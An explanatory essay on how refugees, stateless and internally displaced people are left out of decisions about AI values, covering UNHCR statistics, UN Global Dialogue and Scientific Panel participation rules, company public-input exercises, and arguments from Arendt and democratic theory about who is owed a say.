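# Refugees and stateless people in decisions about what AI should value

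## Refugees, stateless people and the setting of AI's values

AI value-setting means deciding which values, rules and priorities AI systems should follow. These decisions range from small matters, such as how bluntly a chatbot answers, to larger ones, such as which requests it refuses, whose account of a disputed border it gives, and how it weighs a user's wishes against the law of the country the user is in. Companies make most of these decisions and sometimes ask the public for its views. Governments discuss the same questions at the United Nations.

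Many of the ways to take part in decisions about what AI should value depend on a state, an accredited organization or an identity document. These routes poorly suit people who have fled their state or never had one. According to UNHCR's *Global Trends*, the annual statistical report of the UN refugee agency, 117.8 million people, about one in 70, were still displaced by persecution, conflict and violence at the end of 2025. Several million more have no nationality, and most of them have never moved.

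### Where AI's values are set

A company that builds a chatbot first trains a model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to behave as the company wants. Several companies describe this behaviour in a document, which their staff write and the company can change. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These documents cover what the model should refuse, whose instructions it should follow when the company, its business customer and the end user want different things, and how it should handle contested political questions. The company can use the document in training, for instance by having people or other models grade answers against it and adjusting the model towards the answers that score well. A single sentence in such a document can settle whether a model will help someone without papers draft an asylum claim, or which name it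 uses for a people whose own government rejects that name.

Public-input exercises try to give more people a say in what AI should value. Organizers ask a sample of people questions, or let participants propose rules and vote on one another's proposals, then pass the results to a developer. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, did this with about a thousand Americans and trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. Participants have influence but not control, since the company usually decides what to ask and whether to act on the answers.

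International policy affects particular models less directly. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the AI Dialogue), which first met in Geneva in July 2026, and a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), which assesses the evidence. Neither writes rules for chatbots, but what governments agree in such settings can become national law, which companies have to obey. Each of these places has its own rules about who can take part, and nationality matters more in some than in others.

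### Who counts as displaced or stateless

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is a person who is outside their country, has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and cannot or will not turn to that country for protection. In wider usage, the word also covers people who have crossed a border to escape war or general violence. An asylum-seeker has asked for protection and is waiting for a decision. Many will turn out to be refugees. In 2025, authorities granted some form of protection in 43 per cent of their decisions on the merits of individual claims, and UNHCR calculates that the share would be 64 per cent if people recognized as a group were included.

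An internally displaced person has had to leave home but remains in their own country. The usual global figure, from the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, counts people who fled conflict or violence. It excludes people displaced by floods, storms and earthquakes, who numbered another 13.6 million at the end of 2025.

Statelessness differs from refugee status because it depends on a person's legal bond with a state, not on movement. The 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national under the operation of its law. According to UNHCR's *Stateless people*, most refugees have a nationality, and most stateless people live in the country where they were born and have never crossed an international border. People become stateless because a nationality law discriminates against their ethnic group, because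 their mother could not pass on her nationality, or because the state whose nationality they held broke up.

| Group | Number at end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Refugees under UNHCR's mandate | 28.5 million |
| Other people in need of international protection | 7.2 million |
| Palestine refugees under UNRWA's mandate | 6 million |
| Asylum-seekers | 9 million |
| Internally displaced people | 68.7 million |
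| **All forcibly displaced people** | **117.8 million** |
| Stateless people reported to UNHCR | 4.5 million |

The top three rows make up the 41.6 million people whom UNHCR reports as refugees. UNRWA is the separate UN agency for Palestine refugees, and "other people in need of international protection" is UNHCR's heading for people abroad who probably need protection but appear in no other category. The rows for displaced people add up to slightly more than the total because some people in Gaza are both internally displaced and Palestine refugees, and UNHCR counts them only once in the total. UNRWA estimates that they make up 70 per cent of the 2 million internally displaced people there. Rounding accounts for the rest of the difference.

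The total fell by 4 per cent during 2025, the first fall in a decade. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because many of the about 14.7 million people who went back to their countries or home areas did so under pressure or returned to places that were still unsafe. UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026) also gives the same total, 117.8 million, for April 2026.

About 1.6 million people are both stateless and displaced, so adding the totals for the two groups would count them twice. Most of them are Rohingya, a people from Myanmar who are the largest stateless group in the world, with 1.8 million people, or 41 per cent of all stateless people reported to UNHCR. Some 1.2 million Rohingya live in Bangladesh as stateless refugees, and a further 225,200 are stateless and internally displaced within Myanmar. The 931,000 stateless people reported in Côte d'Ivoire and the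 roughly 610,000 in Thailand are almost all living where they have long lived, so a policy written for refugees would not cover them.

### How many people are stateless

For more than a decade UNHCR gave "at least" ten million as its best estimate of the world's stateless population, and people still quote the number. It was never a count. Writing in the agency's own technical series, Chen, Nahmias and Steinmueller (2019), in *UNHCR Statistical Reporting on Statelessness*, conceded that the figure rested on no robust or transparent demographic method and was therefore of limited use for tracking progress or making policy. UNHCR's annual report of June 2019 gave no specific total and spoke only of millions, as the Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion's *Statelessness in numbers* (2019) pointed out at the time. (The article *Improving official statistics on stateless people* dates the change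 to the edition for 2020. The older figure evidently lingered in other UNHCR material for a while.)

UNHCR now bases its published figure for stateless people on what countries report, plus some studies by UNHCR and its partners. The first such tally, in the agency's report for 2004, was just under 1.5 million people in 41 countries. The total was 3.9 million in 78 countries at the end of 2018 and 4.5 million in 100 countries at the end of 2025. Much of the growth probably reflects better coverage. For example, UNHCR attributes the latest rise in Bangladesh mainly to biometric enrolment of Rohingya, some of whom had arrived years before.

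The count of stateless people is almost certainly too low. About half of all countries report no figures, including several with large known stateless populations, and some others report on only part of theirs, according to the *Global Overview* by the Global Alliance to End Statelessness, a coalition of states, UN agencies, civil society and stateless-led groups. In 2019 Chen and colleagues named China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, which together had 42 per cent of the world's population, as countries with suspected stateless populations that did not report them. Governments that do report often rely on existing records, such as residence permits, and so miss people with no papers. Stateless people may also have good reason to avoid officials who are trying to count them, and some do not know that they are stateless. For political reasons, a government may leave out an unwanted minority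 by insisting that it belongs to the country next door.

Some countries' figures could instead be too high. The 4.5 million includes people of undetermined nationality, who lack proof of citizenship and have links to more than one state, and *Improving official statistics on stateless people* warns that many of them are not stateless. This overcount seems unlikely to outweigh the undercount caused by half the world's governments reporting no figures.

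The main rival estimate is more than 15 million. It comes from the Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion's *The World's Stateless* (2014), and the way the Institute built it up matters more than the total:

- It began with the 3.5 million people then in UNHCR's statistics, and found conservative estimates elsewhere for about 2.5 million more.
- It added some 2.1 million Palestinians who had never been displaced from the West Bank or Gaza and whose nationality was ambiguous. This made just over eight million.
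- Because so many countries had no data, it judged that UNHCR's ten million was well founded.
- It then added groups that UNHCR left out of its statelessness figures to avoid double counting or because another agency was responsible for them: some 3.5 million Palestine refugees without a nationality, and no fewer than 1.5 million stateless refugees from elsewhere.

Whether the total is ten or fifteen million depends almost entirely on whom to include. Raising it from eight million to ten is a reasonable adjustment for missing data, but nobody has counted those people. In 2019 the Institute repeated its estimate of at least 15 million because it judged that nothing had changed enough to alter it, so the underlying work is now twelve years old.

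Larger estimates need more caution. *Improving official statistics on stateless people* suggests that the true number may be in the tens of millions, and mentions a World Bank estimate that more than a billion people have no proof of identity. But the Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *Solutions to Ending Childhood Statelessness* (2026) notes that people without documents are not necessarily stateless, though lacking documents can put them at risk of becoming so. The defensible position is that 4.5 million is the reported minimum and that the real number is considerably higher, though nobody knows by how much. UNHCR's *Update on statelessness, including the Global Alliance* (2026) similarly refers to millions more who appear in no existing data.

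An organizer needs a list or a census to draw a representative sample for a public-input exercise, and stateless people are often missing from both.

### Three failures of representation

A government is supposed to represent its people internationally, and they are supposed to be able to influence or replace it at home. Stateless people, refugees and internally displaced people each lose this connection at a different point.

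Stateless people have no government of their own. The human rights system allows states to reserve some rights for citizens, including the right to take part in government, and the Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion observes that this puts those rights out of reach for stateless people everywhere. No state has a duty to take up their case abroad as it would for a national. Hannah Arendt wrote that such people lack "the right to have rights". Statelessness can last for generations, even in families that never move. In Syria, a 1962 census in Al-Hasakah deprived an estimated 120,000 Kurds of their nationality, and a presidential decree annulled it only in January 2026. The decree took effect in April, and about 9,000 applications for nationality followed in the first weeks.

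Most refugees are still formally citizens of the state they fled. A delegate from that government may formally represent them in a UN meeting yet be the last person they would choose, and the country where they now live generally treats them as foreigners with no vote in national elections. This rarely changes with time. Seventy per cent of refugees under UNHCR's mandate have been in exile for five years or more, but only 93,500 were reported as naturalized or granted permanent residence in 2025, roughly one in 380. Even that overstates the number who gained a vote, since 20,400 of them received permanent residence in Canada rather than citizenship. *Nearly 118 million people were displaced by conflict, persecution last year* (Brito, 2026) reports that UNHCR's chief statistician named new citizenships among the reasons for the fall in displacement. Although the data are incomplete, with 29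 countries reporting, the statistician can only have meant a small contribution. Asylum-seekers are in an even weaker position, because the host state has not yet decided whether they may stay.

Internally displaced people usually keep their citizenship, and with it a legal right to vote and a government with a seat at the UN. But that government may be a party to the war that uprooted them, or may have lost control of the place where they are. Sudan has 9.1 million internally displaced people. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the armed group M23 forced displacement camps around Goma to close after it captured the city. In Haiti, where 1.4 million people are internally displaced, gangs fight over territory in the capital. Citizenship in these places does not guarantee that anyone in government is able or willing to carry a displaced person's views to a meeting on AI. Internally displaced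 people make up 58 per cent of all displaced people, so a scheme that counts only those who have crossed a border leaves out the majority.

These failures can affect the same person. A Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh has no nationality and has fled the only country with which she has a historical tie. If Bangladesh spoke about her interests at the AI Dialogue, it would do so as her host, with its own interests in how long she stays. A Rohingya displaced inside Myanmar does not even have a host country that might speak about his interests, because he lives under the government that does not recognize him as a national.

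## Who may take part in AI value-setting, and where nationality counts

Participation requirements keep refugees and stateless people out of the bodies that discuss or decide what AI should value, though hardly any of these bodies have a written rule against them. The United Nations usually requires a participant to have a government, an organization or an identity document, and often two of the three. Companies and survey projects mostly choose people by where they live. This suits people without a nationality better, but it also tends to make them hard to distinguish from citizens of the country they are in.

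### Seats on the Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325, sets the rules for the Scientific Panel and the AI Dialogue. For the Panel, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years. He must choose them for their expertise, balance the list by region and gender, and give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system may not serve.

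The selection rules do not exclude stateless scientists. The cap prevents three people of the same nationality from serving together, but it does not require members to have a nationality and, read literally, does not apply to people who have none. Candidates could also answer the open call without a government's nomination. A nomination presumably helps, however, and stateless candidates are among the least likely to get one. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, a UN press release on EIN Presswire, puts the number of candidates at more than 2,600, so roughly one in 65 succeeded.

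Most displaced people are excluded much earlier, because Panel members must have "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields". A refugee with that expertise would serve in a personal capacity and would not formally represent anyone. UN employees cannot be members, which also excludes UNHCR staff. Governments have another chance to give their views once the Panel is at work, because up to twice a year its co-chairs hear from the plenary of the General Assembly, where member states hold the seats.

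### Attending the AI Dialogue in Geneva

The resolution describes the Dialogue as "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", but the registration rules for the first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, were narrower. The United Nations asked every participant to upload a copy of a valid passport or national identity document. Government delegates also needed a diplomatic note listing their delegation, and people from NGOs, universities and companies needed a letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organization or department. Nobody could register as an individual. A refugee from an NGO therefore needed both a state-issued identity document and a letter from the organization, and the organizers still reviewed every request.

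The rules did not mention the travel documents that many refugees and stateless people carry in place of a passport. Under article 28 of both the 1951 and the 1954 conventions, states that have joined them issue these documents to refugees and stateless people staying lawfully on their territory. The documents look much like passports, and many border authorities accept them. The UN's registration staff may well have accepted them too, so the omission was not necessarily a ban. But applicants could not tell from the rules, and someone whose papers are usually the wrong kind may decide not to apply. A short phrase on the form saying whether these documents are accepted would remove the doubt.

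The rule against individuals applied to everyone, including Swiss citizens living near the conference centre. But a Swiss citizen had a government delegation there, answerable to a parliament she helps to elect. A stateless person had no such delegation, so a letter from an organization mattered more to her. The published rules asked for a letterhead and a signature but did not mention proof of legal registration, so a small refugee-led organization might have qualified. A larger sponsor can also help, as when UNHCR (2026) supported five young refugee innovators to attend an AI summit in Nairobi in May 2026.

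More than 3,000 people took part in Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries and people from more than 1,000 organizations outside government, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue. The breakdown is by country and organization, so it doesn't show whether any refugees or stateless people took part.

Admission to the hall did not guarantee a chance to speak. In the thematic discussions, people who wanted to speak from the floor had to sign up beforehand. Five civil society coalitions reported in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that governments and other participants had few opportunities to engage with each other directly. They asked the UN to help with visas, particularly for people from the Global South, and to give those who could not attend or could not speak a meaningful way to contribute.

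The UN also arranged travel support for selected participants from developing countries. The ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry contributed money or help in kind. One of the German foundations, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, described its scheme in *Global Majority AI Fellowship* as a way to bring more people from the Global South into the Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 also encourages donors to help "representatives and stakeholders of developing countries". A refugee living in such a country could fit that wording if the selectors count her as coming from the country where she lives, but travel funding is of little use to someone without a travel document.

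### Writing to the AI Dialogue

The written consultation was the most open part of the process. Both individuals and organizations could contribute until 30 April 2026, and the UN received 1,532 submissions. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. The UN says the submissions informed the agenda. It also published them online, which might deter refugees who have reason to be careful about what their host state reads.

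The consultation also gives some reason to doubt that governments' priorities represent everyone else's. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Respondents chose to write in, so their views are weak evidence about whole populations. Still, a person who can reach the UN only through a government must rely on that government sharing her priorities.

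At least one submission, from the Digital Empowerment Foundation, lists "refugees and stateless persons" among the groups that global discussions of AI governance leave out (Kanjilal, 2026, *Advancing Inclusive, Rights-Based, and Community-Centered AI Governance*). The Foundation is an Indian organization that works on internet access in poor communities. Its list has nine entries, including Dalits and Adivasis, and frontline public service workers. The submission makes no separate proposal for refugees and stateless people.

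Other groups that pressed for wider participation overlooked refugees and stateless people. The five civil society coalitions asked for special attention to organizations of ethnic groups, Indigenous Peoples, small-scale food producers, workers, women and girls, LGBTIQ+ people and youth. Some displaced people belong to those groups, but the list includes no group defined by having no state. The Dialogue's two Co-Chairs ended by summarizing four areas where they saw views converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces these areas, which single out children for protection but mention neither refugees nor stateless people.

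### New York and the consultations of 2027

The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN has not yet published its registration rules, so the organizers still have time to say which documents they will accept. Getting into the United States is a separate difficulty. Under the Headquarters Agreement of 1947, the US government must not impede several groups of people from travelling to the UN, including those the UN invites on official business. They still need a visa and a travel document to put it in. In June 2025 the United States also suspended entry for most nationals of Myanmar, and it is hard to predict how an official would apply that suspension to a stateless Rohingya.

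The talks around the second Dialogue may matter more than the meeting itself. The UN General Assembly also asked its Co-Chairs to run consultations in which governments settle on "common understandings" about which parts of AI governance most need international attention. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy, at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

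The Co-Chairs have to take contributions from other stakeholders into account, but the agreement is between governments. Having a state matters more at this stage than at any other in the UN process. An NGO worker with the right papers could get to Geneva with a letter from an organization, but that letter does not make her a party to the consultations.

### The proposed citizens' track

Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, is building a coalition for a "citizens' track" alongside the Dialogue. The track would let people take part without relying on governments or professional advocates. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) sets out the plan that Connected by Data submitted to the UN. Communities around the world would hold their own discussions of AI and report to the 2027 Dialogue.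 In the longer run, a transnational assembly of ordinary people would help shape the agenda and have time on it, and the organizers would track what happened to the public's contributions.

At an early workshop, people planning the track objected that the word "citizen" in the name has connotations of "blood and soil" in some places and can exclude immigrants and refugees, according to notes by Connected by Data. Some suggested reclaiming the word through the idea of global citizenship. The coalition kept the name. The submission to the UN mentions visas and funding as barriers and includes a request for funders to support groups that can reach people who are not online, but its list of under-represented voices omits refugees and stateless people.

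Citizens' assemblies could work better for refugees and stateless people than the name suggests. Davies points to a global assembly that drew 100 people by lot for the 2025 UN climate summit in Brazil and gave them more than 40 hours to learn and deliberate. A similar assembly in 2021 first selected locations at random, weighted by population density, and local organizations then recruited people there. This method can select a refugee camp as easily as a town, and people don't need a passport to be picked. However, the local organization would have to be willing to recruit camp residents, and the authorities would have to allow it.

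Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* records that the coalition launched the track at a roundtable. Members also helped run a booth at the AI for Good expo in Geneva in July 2026. Resolution 79/325 does not provide for the track. It is currently a proposal with supporters, and governments could ignore its assemblies' conclusions.

### Companies and public-input projects

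Nationality matters less in the exercises that companies and researchers run. In collective alignment work published in August 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people living in 19 countries to rank possible answers to prompts on which people's values differ. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec and changed the document in some of the places where they differed. The public data include each participant's country of residence and details such as age, gender and education, but not their nationality or whether they had been displaced.

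A refugee could therefore have taken part without anyone asking her nationality. If one did, her answers went into the figures for her host state, and nobody can now check whether refugees there wanted something different from their neighbours.

The experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023 covered only the United States, with a sample balanced by age, gender, income and region. It might conceivably have included a Rohingya woman resettled in Chicago, but not anyone in a camp in Asia. Company staff wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Instead of sampling the public, they asked outside experts and earlier versions of the company's model, Claude, for comments. There was no rule about country, but outsiders needed an invitation to comment.

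The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys unconnected to the UN meeting, have a much wider reach. In each round, roughly a thousand people across more than 60 countries answer questions about AI, including some in their own words, and vote on what others have written. The project breaks down the results by country, among other things. Here too, a displaced person who took part would count towards a country's result.

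Choosing people by residence is fairer than choosing them by nationality, because it does not depend on where they legally belong. However, organizers cannot tell from residence alone whether they have reached any displaced people. An optional question about displacement would help, but a handful of respondents from a single camp may be easy to identify, and some people survive by not telling strangers their legal status.

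None of these exercises gave participants standing, meaning a recognized right to be heard. The organizers chose whom to ask and could choose different people next time.

### One teacher, every route

A hypothetical Rohingya woman teaches children in a camp near Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. Her legal position is common there. Myanmar does not recognize her as a national. Bangladesh has joined neither the 1951 refugee convention nor the 1954 statelessness convention, so it has no duty under them to issue her a travel document. She has a registration card issued jointly by the Bangladeshi government and UNHCR, and she needs permission to leave the camp. She wants to comment on how chatbots describe her people.

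| Route | What would admit her | What would stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | An open call that does not require a government's nomination | The demand for outstanding expertise in AI |
| AI Dialogue, Geneva 2026 | A signed letter from an organization, perhaps a refugee-led one | No passport or national identity document, no travel document for a Swiss visa, and the need for permission to leave |
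| Travel support | Living in a developing country | The support would pay for the journey but not supply the papers |
| Written submission | A portal open to individuals | Nothing in the rules, though she would need to get online and might fear publication |
| AI Dialogue, New York 2027 | Unknown until the UN publishes the rules | The same missing papers, and the need for a US visa |
| Intergovernmental consultations, 2027 | Only an indirect hearing, through stakeholders' contributions | She has no government to take part for her |
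| OpenAI's collective alignment | Selection by residence, if the organizers cover Bangladesh | Recruitment that does not reach the camp |
| Anthropic's 2023 exercise | Nothing | Living outside the United States |
| Anthropic's 2026 constitution | An invitation to comment as an expert | No way to put herself forward |
| Global Dialogues survey | Selection by residence | Recruitment that does not reach the camp |
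| Citizens' track | A community discussion held in the camp | Someone has to organize it and get permission |

Her registration card is the one doubtful item. It is an official identity document issued by a national authority, but it does not make her a national of any country. Only the organizers could say whether it would have counted as a "national identity document" at the registration desk in Geneva, and even if it had, she could not have used it to board a plane.

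A Bangladeshi teacher in the nearest town would face some of the same barriers. She could not have gone to Geneva as an individual either. She too would have needed an organization, a Swiss visa and somebody to pay, and OpenAI was no more likely to ask her opinion than that of anyone else in a country of over 170 million people. But because of her nationality, she can apply for a passport and travel to the capital without asking permission. Her government will also be able to take part in the 2027 consultations, and although it may not care what she thinks, she is one of the people it is supposed to represent.

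Suppose instead that the Rohingya teacher had been resettled in Switzerland and held a Swiss travel document, while remaining stateless. She would need no visa for Geneva. With a letter from a Rohingya organization, she would have had a fair chance of getting a badge, depending on how the staff read the word "passport". She would still have no government to speak for her as a national, but most of the practical barriers would be gone. Statelessness shuts her out of the intergovernmental stage wherever she lives. At the other stages, the main obstacles are lacking papers and being confined to a camp, which many refugees who have a nationality also face.

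### Open forums that bind nobody

A diplomat might reply that all this matters very little, because the forums are open to civil society and bind nobody. Much of this is true. The UN says the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum". The Co-Chairs' summary contains their own observations and commits no one, and resolution 79/325 requires the Panel's reports to be non-prescriptive. The UN presents this as an advantage, since countries can talk as equals when they have no text to negotiate. In the diplomat's view, a refugee who couldn't attend the Geneva meeting missed only two days of speeches, which she could have watched on UN Web TV.

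The claim of openness is less convincing than the claim that nothing is binding. Many civil society organizations were present, but they help a displaced person only if one of them raises her concerns, and the coalitions' own list of neglected groups shows how easily even sympathetic organizations forget her. The UN's idea of inclusion is also mostly about countries. Its press release promised "every government an equal seat". That is a real gain for Bangladesh over forums that a few rich states dominate, but it helps the teacher only to the extent that Bangladesh chooses to speak for her.

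In July 2026, it was reasonable to answer objections about who takes part by saying that the Dialogue is not binding. That answer will be weaker in 2027, because common understandings among governments, though not law, can determine which subjects the next round of rules covers. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies do not yet agree on what safeguards AI needs or who should set them. It is much easier to add a subject to a list of priorities while people are still drawing it up. However, letters from organizations carry less weight in the consultations than in any other part of the process. For displaced and stateless people to influence the consultations, somebody will have to send the Co-Chairs a contribution that specifically mentions these groups, and it would help if at least one government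 took it up.

The reply does not work for company documents. A model specification has no legal force, but the company trains its models to follow it, so it affects everyone who uses them, including people in the camps. Being in the next sample of people OpenAI asks about its Model Spec would probably help the teacher more than a badge for New York. She would not need a passport to take part, but the organizers would have to recruit in the camp.

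## The argument that people without a state are owed a say

A company may survey people in a refugee camp because it wants better data or because it believes it owes them a say. The reason matters when money runs short, because a company can drop a useful survey more easily than one it feels obliged to run. The argument that refugees are owed a say usually starts with Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political theorist who was stateless from 1937, when the Nazi government stripped her of her nationality, until she became an American citizen in 1951.

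### Arendt and the right to have rights

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt asked why the rights of man had failed the people who most needed them. Her argument runs as follows:

1. The declarations of the eighteenth century, such as the French one of 1789, ascribed rights to human beings as such. No government had granted these rights, so no government could take them away.
2. In practice, people relied on the courts, police and parliaments of their own state to enforce them. While nearly everyone belonged to a state, hardly anyone noticed that the rights of man worked only as the rights of citizens.
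3. After the First World War, empires collapsed and several governments cancelled the nationality of whole groups. Millions of people now had nothing to appeal to except being human, and no authority would enforce their rights on that ground.
4. Their deepest loss was not of any single right. A prisoner loses his liberty without becoming rightless. Stateless people lost a place in the world where their opinions counted and their actions had effects.
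5. There must therefore be a prior right to belong to a political community that judges people by what they do and say. Arendt called this the right to have rights.

The fourth step matters most for AI value-setting. Arendt accepted that refugees interned by a democracy might speak more freely than the subjects of a dictator, but she called this "a fool's freedom", because nothing the refugees thought mattered to anyone. The Rohingya teacher in Cox's Bazar could write to every AI company, but on Arendt's account the teacher lacks a position that would oblige somebody to take her letter seriously.

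Arendt was much less sure who should provide that position. She thought humanity as a whole would have to guarantee the right to have rights, but doubted that it could. She did not trust a world government to do it either, since a majority of mankind might one day vote to get rid of a minority. An AI company could therefore accept her whole argument and still reply that states should provide membership.

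### Readings of Arendt, and the reply from human rights law

Seyla Benhabib, in *The Rights of Others* (2004), pointed out that the phrase uses "right" in two senses. The first is a moral claim on all of humanity to be recognized as a member somewhere, and the second covers the legal rights that members then have. She concluded that a country may regulate who enters but may not permanently deny citizenship to the people who live there. For the teacher, this would mean a nationality and a vote, which would be worth far more than a place in a survey, but very few refugees obtain either in any given year.

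Jacques Rancière thought Arendt's argument left universal rights with no purpose, because they add nothing for citizens, who already have rights, and are worthless to people with no state. In *Who Is the Subject of the Rights of Man?* (2004), he answered that people can give these rights a purpose by acting as if they already had the rights that others deny them. His example was Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that a woman entitled to mount the scaffold was also entitled to mount the speaker's platform. Refugees who organize and make demands before anyone has invited them fit this account well. The account is less helpful after they make their demands, because an institution can ignore them.

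A more damaging reply to Arendt is that her premise is out of date. When she wrote, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was three years old and not legally binding, and the Refugee Convention had only just been drafted. Treaties have since obliged states to respect most human rights of everyone under their jurisdiction, regardless of nationality. Peter (2013), in *The Human Right to Political Participation*, even writes that the rise of human rights ended state sovereignty's place as the main political norm in global affairs. In many countries a stateless person can now challenge her detention in court, which few could do in the 1930s.

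In *Rightlessness in an Age of Rights* (2015), Ayten Gündoğdu agreed that the law had changed but argued that rightlessness had survived in new forms, among people whom states detain, deport or leave in camps for decades. These people have legal rights, but what they get often depends on an official's discretion or a donor's compassion.

Each side is correct about some rights. The law has moved away from the world Arendt described on detention and torture, but it has moved very little on having a say, because the same treaties that extended other rights to everyone reserved political participation for citizens.

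### Everyone affected, or everyone under coercion

Theorists of democracy start from a particular decision and ask who should have a say in it. The principle of all affected interests gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects. The principle of all subjected gives one to everyone whom an authority forces to live under its rules. Neither principle depends on nationality, so both can include stateless people. But they give quite different results for an AI model that people use worldwide.

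| Person | All affected interests | All subjected to coercion |
|---|---|---|
| A refugee who asks a chatbot for help with her asylum claim | Included, since a refusal or a bad answer could cost her protection | Probably not, since the company cannot make her use it |
| A stateless man who has never been online, but whose people the model describes to millions | Included, if the descriptions affect how others treat him | No |
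| An asylum-seeker whose interviewer relies on the model's summary of her file | Included | Included, though her claim is mainly against the state |
| An investor in a rival AI company | Included, since the model's success costs him money | No |

*Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies the first principle to AI. It argues that every individual and community affected by AI systems has a "Right to AI", meaning a right to help set the systems' objectives and limits as well as to contest their outputs. The idea comes from Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", which concerns the people who live in a place. This suits refugees, who live in a place without being its nationals. But the paper often calls holders of the right "citizens", probably in the loose sense common in writing about participation. An organizer who took the word literally and recruited from an electoral roll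 would leave out stateless people.

As the investor in the table shows, being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. Robert Nozick made the same objection to the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), using the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband affects all four deeply, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. An AI company might say that decisions about its model are likewise its own to make. The comparison becomes less convincing as more people depend on the model and have no real alternative to it.

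It is also hard to limit who gets a say. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can know whom a decision will affect before knowing the options, and that the options depend on who is deciding. He concluded that the only safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means giving nearly everyone a say on nearly everything. This is less absurd for a model with hundreds of millions of users than for a town council.

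A constituency of the whole world would include stateless people but give them almost no weight. A representative sample of a thousand people would contain about 14 displaced people and, going by the reported total of stateless people, would more likely than not contain none who were stateless. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) proposes a principle that could address this: giving people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Stateless people would then have a lot of influence when a company decides how its model should discuss nationality, but no more than anyone else when it decides how often the model should use humour. However, someone would have to judge the stakes, and at present that would be the company.

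The second principle, by contrast, leaves out too many people. Arash Abizadeh used it in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) to argue that a state must justify its border controls to foreigners because it enforces the controls against them. David Miller replied that keeping someone out of one country does not coerce her, because she can still go elsewhere. That is a poor answer to a stateless person whom no other country has to admit. The principle therefore gives displaced people a strong claim to a say over AI systems used at borders and in asylum and citizenship decisions, but not obviously over a chatbot they are free to close.

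Nancy Fraser's *Scales of Justice* (2008) extends the subjection principle to anyone subject to a structure of governance that sets the basic rules of their social life, even if no state runs it. An AI company could come under this version if its model became the only practical way for camp residents to get legal information. On the whole, the affected interests principle seems better for company documents, provided that it accounts for how much each person has at stake, while the subjection principle works better for governments. A displaced person's claim is hardest to dismiss when both principles apply.

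### Whether host states already represent everyone

A defender of the UN system could object that refugees and stateless people do not need separate representation, because states already represent everyone on their territory. A host government pays for roads and police in refugee areas and knows the local conditions. If refugees also had their own seats, they might be represented twice, while citizens living nearby would be represented only once.

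The argument that a host state can represent refugees resembles one once made against votes for women. In his essay *Government* (1820), James Mill held that women needed no vote because the interests of almost all of them were included in those of their fathers or husbands. The argument fails for refugees, as it did for women, because even a well-meaning government has interests of its own, and refugees cannot vote it out if it puts those first. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25* (1996) treats accountability through elections as part of what it means for citizens to take part through representatives. By that standard, a host state does not represent refugees, though it may still look after them.

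The objection is stronger for internally displaced people, who normally have the legal right to vote, though they may not be able to use it. The worry about fairness to citizens is also reasonable, and the Independent Declaration later narrowed its text because of it.

### Political participation in international law

Article 25 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives "every citizen" the right to take part in public affairs, vote and stand for election. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, contrasts this with the Covenant's other rights, which states must guarantee to everyone within their territory and jurisdiction. Refugees and stateless people therefore have the freedoms of expression, peaceful assembly and association, although governments may restrict these on grounds such as national security.

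The Committee's definition of public affairs includes international policymaking. A Bangladeshi citizen therefore has a right to influence what her government does at the AI Dialogue, through elections and public debate. The Rohingya teacher may publish an essay on the same subject, but nobody has a duty to read it. Article 25 places obligations on states, not companies, so when OpenAI revises its Model Spec, the treaty gives the citizen no more right to a say than the teacher. But the citizen can vote, and her vote may one day help produce a law that the company must obey.

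Harley and Hobbs (2020), in *The Meaningful Participation of Refugees in Decision Making Processes*, found no rule of international law that requires decision-makers to include refugees. The 1951 Refugee Convention says almost nothing about political rights in the host country, and its article on association covers only trade unions and non-political, non-profit associations. These limits were partly deliberate. At the drafting sessions in 1950, some delegates feared that refugees would meddle in their hosts' politics or serve another country's interests.

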